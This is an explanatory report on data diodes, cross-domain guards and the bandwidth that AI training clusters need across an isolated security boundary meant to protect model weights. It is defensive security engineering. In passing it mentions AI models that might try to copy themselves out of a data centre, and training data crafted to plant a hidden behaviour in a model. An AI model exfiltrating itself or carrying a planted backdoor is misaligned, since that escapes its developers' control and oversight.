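# Throughput of Commercial Data Diodes and Cross-Domain Guards Compared With AI Training Clusters

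## Data diodes, guards and the boundary of an isolated AI cluster

A data diode is a network device whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. A cross-domain guard inspects each item passing between two networks of different sensitivity and lets through only what its rules allow. Defence organisations and operators of industrial plants use both to connect networks that they would otherwise keep apart. Security specialists now want AI developers to isolate the clusters on which they train and run their most capable models, but an isolated cluster still has to take in data and send out results. Isolation is meant to protect the models' weights, the learned numbers that hold their capabilities. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can run it without the developer's restrictions.

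Vendors rate most diodes and guards at 1 to 10 gigabits per second (Gbps), and a few at 100 Gbps. A byte is eight bits, so a 10 Gbps device carries at most 1.25 gigabytes a second. Running continuously at full speed, it needs 9.3 days to move one petabyte (PB), which is a million gigabytes. Moving 1 PB takes about 93 days at 1 Gbps and about 22 hours at 100 Gbps. Whether these rates are a problem depends on how much data a cluster has to move across its boundary, which depends on where its owners draw that boundary.

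### Four kinds of device

A security domain is a network that runs under a single security policy. Where two domains meet, engineers call the more trusted one the high side and the less trusted one the low side (Australian Cyber Security Centre, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions*, 2019). For an AI cluster, the high side is the network that holds the weights, and the low side is everything outside it, such as the developer's office network or the internet. Inbound traffic runs from the low side to the high side, and outbound traffic runs the other way.

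The data diode is the simplest of the devices. *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks*, a page by the vendor Owl Cyber Defense, describes it as one circuit that can only send and one that can only receive. Data from the first network enters the send-only circuit, crosses the link and leaves through the receive-only circuit into the second network. A certification document in the sec-certs archive describes ST Engineering's 328X diode similarly, with one interface for the sending network, one for the receiving network, and one-way transmission at the physical layer, meaning in the signal itself. Software cannot reverse the flow, so even an attacker who controls the computers on both sides cannot send anything backwards through the device. A diode does not examine the data it carries, so malware passes through it intact.

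Most network software relies on replies, which a bare diode cannot carry. For example, a program that copies a file over TCP, the protocol beneath much of the internet's traffic, waits for the far end to acknowledge what has arrived. A unidirectional gateway gets around this with a server on each side of the one-way hardware. The sending server accepts and acknowledges the file as an ordinary destination would, then passes the contents across in a protocol that needs no reply. The receiving server rebuilds the file and offers it to machines on its own side. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accordingly describes a unidirectional gateway as a combination of one-way hardware and software that replicates databases and emulates servers. An earlier edition of NIST's guide to industrial control systems, quoted in Owl Cyber Defense's *Comments on the Upcoming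 NIST Special Publication 1800-25A*, gives "unidirectional gateway" as another name for a data diode, so older documents may use the two terms for the same thing.

A guard ends the incoming connection, checks each message or file against rules on its format and contents, and then either blocks it or sends it on, sometimes altered, over a new connection. The definition does not restrict a guard to one direction, although the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that guards typically filter data leaving a network. The Centre also warns that a product sold as a guard may lack some of the protections a complete system needs. C4ISRNET's *Defensive cyber operation enclaves can support secure sharing of data* (2022), a trade-press article on military networks, describes guards as adaptable to particular policies and data types, and diodes as a fast way to move data in one direction.

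A cross-domain solution (CDS) is an approved system that moves data between networks of different sensitivity. Diodes and guards are usually components of a CDS. In the simplest arrangement the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes, data enters from an authenticated user or machine. The CDS blocks everything by default, filters the data and, where possible, converts it into a standard format to remove hidden content. Approved items then cross a diode and reach the destination in usable form, and the system logs its decisions. For traffic in both directions, the Centre recommends two physically separate paths, commonly with a diode on each and different filters for each direction.

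An organisation that has bought the components may still need accreditation, which is official approval of a device, or of one installation of it, for use between particular domains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that risk acceptance for one cross-domain solution does not automatically apply to another, even if the two share parts.

### Why direction matters

The same diode protects different things depending on which way its owner points it.

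If a data diode points inwards, towards the cluster, an attacker can still get malicious code in by hiding it in a dataset, and the code may run. But the code cannot send the model weights, or even confirmation that it arrived, back through the diode. The attacker can keep sending instructions but gets no feedback by that path. This protection of confidentiality is why defence networks use inbound diodes to bring unclassified material into classified systems.

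The argument does not extend to integrity, the protection of data and systems from unauthorised changes. Malicious code that needs no reply can still corrupt a training run or delete files. Training data can also do harm without containing any code, because an attacker may craft examples that pass through an inbound diode unchanged and teach the model a hidden behaviour that appears only after training.

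Operators of industrial control systems often install diodes facing outward, so that readings can leave a plant but no command can enter over the same link. An AI cluster that sent its telemetry (measurements and logs about its hardware and training runs) through an outbound diode would gain the same protection from remote commands, but the diode would let secrets out as easily as temperature readings. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, in the terabytes. At 10 Gbps, one terabyte takes 800 seconds to send, a little over 13 minutes.

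A working cluster needs traffic both ways, and installing a diode in each direction restores part of the two-way communication that a single diode blocks. Malicious code can arrive by the inbound path, and the weights can leave by the outbound one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists among its basic threats an attacker who passes malicious software to the high side to leak data through the return path. The two diodes still help, since each path has a fixed direction and its own filters, but the confidentiality of the weights depends on the outbound path's bandwidth and on what inspects its traffic. The inbound path can be made much faster without speeding up theft through the outbound one, though somebody has to trust or check all the additional data that enters.

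### What RAND asks of network isolation

The case for putting data diodes and guards around AI clusters starts from RAND's scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND built the scale from 32 expert interviews and published sources. It defined each level by the attackers a system should be able to withstand, then listed measures a system at that level would need. The table gives shortened definitions and the measures that most directly affect where the model weights are stored and how data reaches or leaves them.

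| Level | Attackers the system should thwart | Main measures around the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Sensitive data stay internal; commercial network security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stay on servers and never travel over public or unencrypted channels |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few, centrally managed copies; staff reach weights only through restricted interfaces |
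| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions in their standard operations | Physically separate systems; hardware limits on output; special-purpose hardware at every external interface |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, or storage inside specialised tamper-resistant hardware |

RAND regarded SL5 as out of reach in 2024. SecurityWeek reported in June of that year that the necessary measures, including completely isolated networks for training and research, could take five years to put in place.

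Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to make SL5 available to AI developers. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps beginning on parts of SL4. Thiergart argued that a thief who obtains the weights can strip out the safety training and use the model for any purpose. Thiergart also named the threats of sabotage by rival states and of AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the data centre. The risk of self-copying makes a hardware boundary more attractive, because a capable model inside the cluster is well placed to find software flaws.

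Sella Nevo, the first-named author of the RAND work, has called for a national programme to develop SL5 protections. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes limits on throughput and air-gapped access (physically separated from less trusted networks) to the most sensitive material. Nevo would begin with small pilot facilities that run trained models but do not carry out large-scale pretraining. Neither Thiergart's talk nor Nevo's essay mentions diodes or guards, so the link to them is indirect. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, data can enter or leave an air-gapped network only on removable media or through a CDS, so a developer who adopts the air gap must either carry drives or install a diode or guard.

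RAND's SL5 requirements mainly restrict what leaves the isolated network. Several people must review and approve any extraction of information, and extractions should be rare. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month across all forms of communication, an amount a 10 Gbps link would transfer in 40 seconds. Weights are exempt from the cap only if they travel inside a device modelled on a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant unit that banks and certificate authorities use to work with secret keys without exposing them. Devices in the network have no wireless modules or USB ports, and staff interact with the system locally and in person except for production-critical uses.

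RAND requires much less on the inbound side. It expects training to take place inside a completely isolated network, so training data must be brought in, but its SL5 benchmark doesn't specify how that data should travel or how fast. The closest RAND comes to describing a one-way inbound channel is at SL3, where it outlines a server with two interfaces. One accepts code and data and returns nothing, and the other returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. RAND mentions data diodes at SL4, as an example of how to copy monitoring logs to a separate network where nobody can edit them.

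RAND also does not list high-bandwidth one-way transfer among the research that SL5 needs. It instead recommends developing HSM-like devices specialised for machine learning, which would hold the weights and allow only limited operations on them. This omission is only weak evidence that fast one-way transfer has been solved, because RAND says it excluded measures that require novel research or have unknown feasibility from the SL5 benchmark. RAND also focused on theft of weights, whereas inbound capacity mainly affects whether a developer can still train models behind the boundary.

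### The SL5 draft and where its boundary runs

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published by the SL5 Task Force in March 2026, is a first attempt at turning RAND's top security level into a standard. It supplements NIST's existing catalogue of security controls and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The acknowledged contributors include Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief information security officer, though the acknowledgement does not imply that either endorses the whole text. The document is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and its authors invite changes.

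The draft describes two boundaries, one inside the other. The outer one surrounds the SL5 Network, which developers would use to build, train and internally deploy their most sensitive models. Thiergart and colleagues require this network to be air-gapped, with no external network connections. It can still span several sites, including remote offices, if every site meets the physical security rules and the links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. Traffic on those links stays inside the SL5 Network, even over long distances.

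The weight enclaves, inside the wider SL5 Network, contain the systems that need direct access to protected weights for training, running the model, fine-tuning and research on the model's internal workings. Only signed, pre-approved code runs there. Other research, including experiments that AI models carry out themselves, takes place in the wider network. Each enclave is in a single facility, and no network link may directly connect two enclaves. Code and requests go in and results come out, under a hardware cap on outbound bandwidth. A single diode could not serve this boundary because data must cross it in both directions.

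It is harder to establish how outside data reaches the SL5 Network. Thiergart and colleagues call external data a critical input to AI development and require developers to hold it in isolated staging until it has passed screening, but they do not say in their network controls what carries it there. Guards and cross-domain devices appear in that part of the draft only in passages it reproduces from NIST's catalogue.

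Definitions elsewhere do not settle whether the draft's ban covers an inbound diode. The Australian Cyber Security Centre counts a data diode as a permanent connection between domains, which it warns probably undermines an air gap unless thorough controls surround it. C4ISRNET describes diodes as creating an air gap. On the Australian reading, the ban would exclude an inbound diode, and developers would have to bring in training data on physical media. Physical media would still carry risk, because the Centre treats a drive that passes between two systems as a temporary connection, often with less filtering and record-keeping than a CDS provides. On the looser reading, a one-way device could feed the staging area directly. The throughput of diodes matters to an SL5 cluster only if the standard adopts something like the looser reading, or developers apply it that way.

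Much of the heaviest traffic in AI training never reaches either boundary. Thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations, continuously exchange intermediate results over dedicated links. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption on those links, but they place the accelerators together inside the enclave. Cost estimates for network taps, which copy traffic so that inspectors can verify how a data centre is being used, reflect the difference in volume. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya puts taps between a data centre and the outside world at under 0.01% of the centre's cost. Taps on the internal traffic come to roughly 0.2 to 1.5%, at least twenty times as much, and would probably have to sample that traffic instead of capturing all of it.

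This placement holds only while one enclave contains the whole training run. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided whether an enclave needs separation at the level of the rack, the room or the building. RAND allows the protected system to be anything from a single device to an entire data centre. If a developer split a run between enclaves in different facilities, the results they exchange would become boundary traffic, and under the draft anything above the outbound cap would have to move on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could synchronise once a day during training by carrying media between them, but concede that geographically distributed training may prove infeasible under their rules.

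When a training run stays in one enclave in one building, datasets, code and software updates go into the enclave. Telemetry and results come out, along with finished models on encrypted media.

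## How much data a training cluster must move across its boundary

The data rate that a boundary has to carry is the volume of data that must cross it divided by the time allowed. With the volume in gigabytes and the time in seconds, the formula is:

required rate in Gbps = 8 × volume ÷ time

The factor of 8 converts bytes to bits. The result is the rate at which complete data must arrive on the far side, so the link itself has to be faster.

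AI developers do not publish how many bytes they move into or out of their training clusters, so this section uses four illustrative cases. Cases A, B and C cover inbound data, and Case T covers outbound telemetry. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read text.

| Case | Data | Volume | Time allowed | Required rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 trillion text tokens at 4 bytes each | 60 TB | 1 day | 5.6 Gbps |
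| B | Mixed web pages, images and video | 10 PB | 1 week | 132 Gbps |
| C | A very large collection, mostly video | 100 PB | 30 days | 309 Gbps |
| T | Telemetry from 100,000 accelerators | 160 MB every second | Continuous | 1.3 Gbps |

The required transfer rate depends as much on the time allowed as on the volume, and the time is easier to change. Case A needs 133 Gbps if the data has to arrive within an hour, and less than 1 Gbps if it can take a week. Spreading Case C over 90 days cuts its rate from 309 to 103 Gbps. A developer who knows months ahead which data a run will use can load it slowly while the accelerators do other work.

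### Traffic that stays inside

The links between accelerators are far faster than anything in the table. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes training a 501-billion-parameter model on 6,144 Nvidia accelerators, each with 400 Gbps of capacity to other racks and much more to accelerators in the same rack. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators with 400 Gbps links has 40 million Gbps of total capacity, about 130,000 times the rate of Case C, but none of that traffic has to leave the building.

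Checkpoints can also stay inside the boundary if the developer puts the storage there. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and the state of its training, from which a run can restart after a failure. Beam's pretraining checkpoints took 7.7 TB each, and Reflection saved one every 250 steps. The token counts in the *Beam Model Technical Report* imply about 473,000 steps in 21.9 days, or one every four seconds on average. At that rate, Reflection saved a checkpoint roughly every 17 minutes, for an average flow of 62 Gbps, eleven times the rate of Case A. If a developer kept its checkpoints in cloud storage outside the boundary, this data would flow outward, and every checkpoint would carry a full copy of the weights that the boundary exists to protect. At four bytes per parameter, Beam's weights take up about 2 TB of the 7.7 TB. Most of the rest is the working data of the optimiser, the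 algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

Outside data normally enters a cluster through a dedicated machine. In the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) call this machine a data transfer node, a gateway between external storage and the cluster's own fast storage. They say some high-security data centres can limit the data rate through their gateways in both directions. A diode or guard for inbound data would sit at this gateway.

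### Case A: a text corpus

English text takes about four bytes per token, whether it is sent as characters or as token IDs. An English token averages about four characters, and each character takes one byte. A token ID is a number that gives the token's position in the model's vocabulary. Beam's vocabulary has 151,936 entries, more than the 65,536 that a two-byte number can distinguish, so software would normally use four bytes per ID. Packing each ID into 18 bits, the fewest that suffice, would shrink Case A from 60 TB to about 34 TB.

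Case A's 15 trillion tokens match the pretraining corpus of Llama 3, a 2024 Meta model that is now mainly of historical interest. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) used that figure as a reference point and set a target of about 20 trillion for the first phase of training. Other 2026 corpora fall above and below Case A. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 10.6 trillion tokens, *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion for the V4-Pro model.

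| Corpus | Tokens (trillions) | Volume at 4 bytes per token | Rate to load in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellum2 | 10.6 | 42 TB | 3.9 Gbps |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 | 50 TB | 4.6 Gbps |
| Beam, without repeats | 13.7 | 55 TB | 5.1 Gbps |
| Case A | 15 | 60 TB | 5.6 Gbps |
| LLM-jp-4, first-phase target | 20 | 80 TB | 7.4 Gbps |
| Beam, with repeats | 23.8 | 95 TB | 8.8 Gbps |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | 132 TB | 12.2 Gbps |

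The token counts are not perfectly comparable because each model divides text into tokens differently. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under the other models' vocabularies its developers tested. A vocabulary that encodes the same text in fewer tokens reduces the volume if the developer sends tokens as numbers, but not if it sends plain text.

Beam appears twice because Reflection trained on some of its data more than once, going through the code 2.3 times on average. The company prepared the whole sequence of training examples in advance, repeats included, and copied it from cloud storage to storage beside the cluster. That meant moving at least 95 TB, plus fields recording where each document began and where it came from. A cluster that repeated and shuffled the data itself would have needed to receive only the 55 TB, but preparing the sequence in advance let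 Reflection check the finished dataset before committing any accelerators. The same practice would suit an isolated cluster, because inspectors could examine the exact data about to cross the boundary.

Even DeepSeek's corpus would cross a link delivering 10 Gbps in 29 hours. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish token counts for their strongest models, so the largest text corpora may be bigger than any in the table, but they would have to be about 80 times the size of DeepSeek's to match Case B's volume.

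### Case B: raw web pages and images

Text reaches petabytes when developers move it before filtering. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes a new archive of the web about once a month. The August 2026 archive holds 2.14 billion pages, or 396 TB uncompressed. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) lists about 93 TB of compressed files for the page captures, but only 6.4 TB for the extracted text. Most of a captured page is formatting code and other material that may never be used to train a language model.

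Reflection started from 245 billion raw web pages from commercial suppliers and a selected part of the public archives. At the August archive's average of 44 kilobytes per compressed page, these pages would occupy about 10.7 PB, close to the volume of Case B. Uncompressed, they would occupy around 45 PB. Both figures are rough because pages from the commercial suppliers may be larger or smaller.

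The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the size of this pool after each filtering step. Removing exact copies left 97 billion documents. The English and technical pages among them contained 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates cut this to 53 trillion, simple rules on length and format to 19.5 trillion, and trained quality classifiers to 9.7 trillion. At 4 bytes per token, these steps reduced the text from 444 TB to 39 TB. Beam's entire corpus without repeats, including source code and scanned documents, is about 1/200 the size of the estimated 10.7 PB of raw pages.

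A developer can therefore greatly reduce its inbound traffic by filtering on the low side, but there are reasons to bring in raw data anyway. Reflection tested many filters by training small models on differently filtered data, and a developer who wants to run such experiments inside the boundary needs the unfiltered pool there. Filtering outside also exposes the developer's methods and means that the model's training data is selected on a less protected network. The SL5 draft places weight enclaves inside a wider isolated network, so the raw pool could go into the wider network and only the finished corpus into an enclave. The outer boundary would then carry a load like Case B, and the inner one a load like Case A.

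Image and video generators also train on data at this scale. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), a report on a family of these models, describes a dataset on the order of 10 PB, streamed to the accelerators during training over a 100 Gbps link. (The report writes the unit as "Pb", which strictly means petabits and would make the dataset eight times smaller.) One pass through 10 PB at that speed takes a little over nine days, so the week allowed in Case B is only slightly more demanding than the system this team built.

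Its engineers ran every image and video through an encoder, a neural network that turns pictures into compact arrays of numbers, and stored the arrays instead of sending pixels. This reduced the amount of data read during training and avoided encoding the same picture again on each pass. The arrays work only with the encoder that made them, so a developer who switched encoders would have to move the whole dataset across the boundary again, unless the original files were already inside.

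### Case C: a video archive

An hour of video takes up far more space than the text a person reads in an hour. At 2 megabits per second, a plausible rate for compressed 720p video, an hour takes up 900 megabytes, the same as 225 million text tokens. Case A's text takes up about as much space as 67,000 hours of this video.

Researchers have already collected much more video than that. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina et al., 2026) describes an open dataset of 80 million videos totaling 13.5 million hours, with a median resolution of 720p. The dataset would occupy about 12 PB at 2 megabits per second and about 30 PB at 5 megabits per second. Nvidia used more than 20 million hours of raw video for its Cosmos model, according to the survey *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026). That video would occupy more than 18 PB at the lower rate and more than 45 PB at the higher rate.

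Both fall short of the 100 PB in Case C, and no developer appears to have published a training dataset of that size, though a developer that wanted one could assemble it. Hochlehnert and colleagues began with 1.3 billion links to videos, tried to download 130 million of them and succeeded with 80 million. If the remaining links worked as often and led to videos of similar length, all 1.3 billion links would yield about 135 million hours of video, or roughly 120 PB at 2 megabits per second. Case C therefore represents a developer that collects most of the openly linked video on the large platforms and keeps it in its original form.

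Filtering shrinks video as drastically as it shrinks web text. The captioned part of LAION-BVD covers 168,000 hours, a little over 1% of the total, or about 150 TB at the lower rate. The survey also describes commercial-grade models trained on 10 to 35 million selected clips. The 1.4 million clips in *SolarWM* (2026), a paper on models that generate long videos, occupy 25.85 TB, or about 18 MB each. At that size, 10 to 35 million clips would take up 185 to 650 TB, and a developer could load them in a week at 2 to 9 Gbps. A developer would therefore need a link of several hundred Gbps only to bring in unfiltered video or to meet an unusually tight deadline.

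### Loading once and refreshing continuously

Reflection could load its text once because text training consumes data slowly. Beam processed 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, an average of about 0.4 Gbps. At the same rate per accelerator, 100,000 accelerators would need about 6.6 Gbps. A larger model would need less, because each token takes more computation.

Some developers keep the main copy of their video data in remote storage. *Uranus* (2026), a report on simulation for training robots, describes a setup in which frequently used files are copied from the remote store to fast disks near the cluster. The remote storage costs about a tenth as much as high-performance storage. If the boundary ran between the remote store and the cluster, the link would have to supply data as fast as the training run used it whenever the local disks lacked the next file, and an interruption could halt the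 run. Moving the full copy inside the boundary would replace this continuous demand with a single large transfer, but would require buying enough storage for all of it.

Regular updates to a text corpus need little capacity. Each archive that Common Crawl published from January to August 2026 held about 380 to 440 TB of uncompressed data. Transferring the compressed page captures of the August archive over 30 days would take 0.29 Gbps. Only about a third of its pages came from URLs that no earlier archive had covered, so a developer who held the older archives and wanted only pages from new URLs would need even less capacity.

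Changes to the data in the middle of a run can be more urgent. LLM-jp-4 started training on the best corpus available and later switched to an improved one. Reflection planned for such a switch with a method it calls tail-patching, which rebuilds only the data not yet used. It applied this to the last 20% of Beam's training steps, or about 4.8 trillion tokens and 19 TB. Moving 19 TB in a day takes 1.8 Gbps, while moving it in an hour takes 42 Gbps. A developer who had stopped thousands of accelerators to wait for new data would want it within the hour, but one who prepared the data while the run continued could move it more slowly.

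Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scored results, produces traffic that can't be estimated from the size of a dataset. Reflection's main campaign ran more than 100 million attempts over about four weeks, or roughly 41 a second. The model's commands ran in disposable computing environments called sandboxes, spread across more than 20 clusters in two clouds and four regions. Even if every attempt had filled Beam's limit of one million tokens and every token had crossed to or from a sandbox, the traffic would have averaged only 1.3 Gbps, not counting the software that each sandbox loads.

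Sandbox traffic suits one-way devices poorly, mainly because each command has to go out and its output has to come back before the model can choose its next action. The volume of data is a smaller difficulty. The SL5 draft would keep these experiments inside the wider isolated network, so the sandboxes' software would have to cross the outer boundary, but the commands and their results would not.

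### Case T: telemetry

Case T assumes that each of 100,000 accelerators reports 100 measurements every second, such as temperature, power draw, memory use and error counts. Each measurement takes 16 bytes, eight for the time and eight for the value. One accelerator produces 12.8 kbps, and the whole cluster produces 1.28 Gbps. That rate is modest for a network link, but it adds up to 415 TB a month, over 8,000 times the 50 GB that RAND's SL5 measures would allow out.

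Sampling the same measurements every millisecond would multiply the flow by a thousand, to 1,280 Gbps out of the cluster, which is four times the rate of Case C.

No developer appears to have published its telemetry rate in bytes per second. Reflection's account comes closest, but it covers measurements of the model, such as the size of the weight updates in each layer, more than the hardware. Reflection first combined each measurement separately across all accelerators at the end of a training step. With about 6,000 accelerators, this took around 15 seconds per step, so the engineers recorded only one step in 100. They then packed the measurements together before combining them, which cut the time to about one second and let them record one step in 10. At Beam's average pace, this gives a reading about every 40 seconds.

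The original obstacle was delay inside the cluster, before the data reached any boundary. The system also stores much less than the raw measurements because it combines values across accelerators. Case T assumes no such reduction, so it is generous. Its main omission is detailed event records, which can be bulky. Reflection continuously recorded what each accelerator's host computer was doing throughout the run, marking each record with the machine and training step.

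Reflection also routinely sent telemetry out of the cluster. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes measurements going to Google's cloud storage, a small core set of them to an outside tracking service, and activity records to the monitoring company Datadog. On-call staff needed the measurements within a minute to catch failures. An isolated cluster could meet that need by keeping the monitoring systems and on-call staff inside the boundary and sending out only summaries.

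### Traffic from serving users

The most explicit published estimate of traffic at a data centre's edge is for inference rather than training. In April 2026, nacicankaya calculated how much data a group of 256 accelerators would send while answering users' requests with a language model.

The calculation uses speeds that DeepSeek published for its own servers. Of the 32 servers in the group, 6 read prompts and 26 write answers. Each of the 26 writes 14,800 tokens a second, for a total of about 385,000. Each token travels to the user in its own formatted message, which repeats details such as the model's name and the time. The example message has 228 characters, which nacicankaya rounds up to 250 bytes. The group therefore sends about 96 megabytes a second, or 0.77 Gbps. A data centre with 200,000 accelerators contains about 780 such groups and would send roughly 600 Gbps.

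Almost all of this traffic is packaging. At 4 bytes per token, the same answers would need about 10 Gbps for the whole data centre, and users' prompts would bring in about 11 Gbps. The estimate assumes that every accelerator serves users at full speed. nacicankaya calls it "minimum traffic for maximum inference use" because other traffic could be larger, and allows for a hundred times as much when estimating the cost of monitoring equipment. According to the post, the estimate was made without concrete data on what crosses the edge of an AI cluster.

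The 600 Gbps figure does not apply to a cluster that only trains, because such a cluster sends no answers to users. It becomes relevant if the same enclave also runs finished models for the developer's staff, which the SL5 draft allows. In that case, removing the packaging before the answers reach the boundary would help more than a faster link, since only about 10 Gbps would then leave even with all 200,000 accelerators answering requests.

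## Why a one-way link delivers less than its rated speed

Delivered throughput is the rate at which complete, verified data arrives on the far side of a boundary, and is the rate that Cases A, B, C and T require. The rated throughput on a vendor's data sheet is usually the speed of the link. Packet headers and redundant data sent to protect against losses take up part of that capacity, and the servers at either end may not keep up with the rest. On an ordinary network, the sender and receiver exchange messages that keep the gap between rated and delivered throughput small, but a data diode blocks all messages from the receiver to the sender.

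### The path of a file

Livermore Computing, which runs the supercomputers of a US nuclear weapons laboratory, uses a one-way link to send files from its unclassified machines to its classified ones. It describes the link as much faster than tape, which it mainly uses to move files in the other direction.

The unidirectional gateway's sending server, or proxy, accepts a file and cuts it into numbered packets. BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* describes a product that does this with the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which sends each packet on its own and expects no reply. Many one-way systems also use forward error correction (FEC), which adds extra packets calculated from the data so that the receiver can rebuild a limited number of missing ones. All the packets then cross the one-way fibre.

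On the high side, each arriving packet goes into the receive buffer, memory that the operating system sets aside. A receiving program takes the packets out, puts them in order and rebuilds any missing ones that it can. It then calculates a checksum, a short number derived from the data, and compares it with the one the sender calculated from the original. If the data has changed, the two will almost certainly differ. The diode vendor Arbit (2021) lists UDP's own checksum as the first of several such checks. Arbit's receiving server can also filter each file and divert any that a filter rejects. Finally, the server writes the file to storage or passes it to another machine over a new connection.

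The sender on the low side of a data diode cannot tell whether a file arrived. An ordinary sender keeps a copy of each packet until the receiver acknowledges it, and resends the packet if no acknowledgement comes. UDPcast, an open-source program for copying files to several machines at once, usually works this way. According to the UDPcast project, its one-way mode ignores acknowledgements and sends a set amount of repair data instead. Without repair data, according to Ubuntu's manual, a receiver in this mode aborts the transfer as soon as it misses one packet. It then prints a list of the missing packets, but behind a diode the list appears on the receiving side, which cannot resend them.

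The receiver also cannot ask the sender to slow down. OPSWAT's *TCP Streaming with MetaDefender Optical Diode* describes the problem for a diode that carries data out of a trusted network. When the destination accepts data more slowly than the link delivers it, the receiving server has to buffer the surplus, and the buffer eventually overflows. For example, if a link delivers 8.5 Gbps and the storage behind it accepts 6 Gbps, the surplus fills a 64 GB buffer in under four minutes, while a training corpus takes hours or days to cross. The operator therefore has to set the sender's speed in advance, low enough for the slowest part of the path.

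### The delivered-throughput formula

Three numbers give the most that a one-way link can deliver:

delivered throughput = link rate × payload share × share of packets that are not repair data

If any server or disk on the path is slower than this, its speed is the limit instead.

The payload share is the fraction of the link's capacity that carries the file. *Achieving reliable UDP transmission at 10 Gb/s using BSD socket* (Christensen and Richter, 2017) explains that each Ethernet packet carries 46 bytes of headers and checksum and needs another 20 bytes of spacing before the next one. A full standard packet carries 1,472 bytes of data and takes up 1,538 bytes on the link, so its payload share is 95.7%. Jumbo frames, larger packets that some network equipment supports, hold up to 8,972 bytes of data, which raises the payload share to 99.3%.

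Very small packets waste much more of the link's capacity. If each 16-byte measurement in Case T travelled in its own packet, 1.28 Gbps of telemetry would take up 6.7 Gbps on the link. A sender can avoid this by putting many measurements in each packet.

With 16 repair packets for every 128 data packets, 88.9% of packets carry data. A 10 Gbps link with standard packets then delivers 10 × 0.957 × 0.889, or about 8.5 Gbps. Sending everything twice instead of using repair packets leaves about 4.8 Gbps.

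| Data per packet | Protection against loss | Payload share | Share that is not repair data | Delivered on a 10 Gbps link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,472 bytes | None | 95.7% | 100% | 9.6 Gbps |
| 1,472 bytes | 16 repair packets per 128 | 95.7% | 88.9% | 8.5 Gbps |
| 1,472 bytes | 32 repair packets per 128 | 95.7% | 80% | 7.7 Gbps |
| 1,472 bytes | 1 repair packet per 2 | 95.7% | 66.7% | 6.4 Gbps |
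| 1,472 bytes | Everything sent twice | 95.7% | 50% | 4.8 Gbps |
| 8,972 bytes | 16 repair packets per 128 | 99.3% | 88.9% | 8.8 Gbps |

The choice of protection against packet loss can determine whether a single device is enough. Loading Case A's text in a day requires 5.6 Gbps. A 10 Gbps link finishes in about 16 hours if the sender adds 16 repair packets per 128, but takes 28 hours if the sender transmits everything twice.

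Disks and checksums can keep a link below its rated speed. *Accelerating Innovation in 6G Research* describes a radio system that records data behind a 100 Gbps link. Its four solid-state drives each write 4 gigabytes a second, so together they can absorb 128 Gbps, but a single drive would limit the link to 32 Gbps. *Liquid Cloud Storage* (2017) reports that a 20-core server could encode or decode data at about 150 Gbps with RaptorQ, a widely used kind of FEC. The same server could calculate MD5 checksums, an older type, at no more than about 4 Gbps. Current processors are faster and can check several files at once, but a single checksum over one very large file could still slow a fast link.

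### Experiments with a $70 diode

The formula takes the amount of repair data as given, but choosing that amount requires knowing how many packets are lost and why. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) measured this on a diode built from about $70 of parts, whereas commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000.

The diode consists of two converters between copper and fibre cable, joined by an optical splitter. The splitter passes some of the sending converter's light to the receiving converter and some back to the sending converter's input. Without that loop, the sending converter would detect no signal and would not bring up the link. Tape covered the receiving converter's output. The 1 Gbps link connected two small desktop computers, first a pair running Linux and then a pair of Apple Mac minis.

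In each trial, the researchers sent 1 gigabit (125 MB) of random data and compared checksums from the two sides. They ran 10,000 trials for each combination of settings. Their basic test program was a short Python script with no repair data, so a single missing packet made the whole transfer fail. The script also recorded a fingerprint of every packet to identify the missing ones.

On Linux, receive-buffer overflows caused 99.99% of the packet loss. The link had delivered the packets, but the receiving program had not emptied the buffer fast enough. By default, Linux gives a program a buffer of 213 kB, which holds about 1.7 milliseconds of traffic at 1 Gbps. If the program stops reading for longer than that, for example while it writes to disk, packets are lost. *G-NetMon* (2011), an account of a network-monitoring system, describes the same problem on older machines. The system's receiver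 lost many packets at 500 Mbps and above when it shared a processor core with a demanding program, and none when it had a core to itself.

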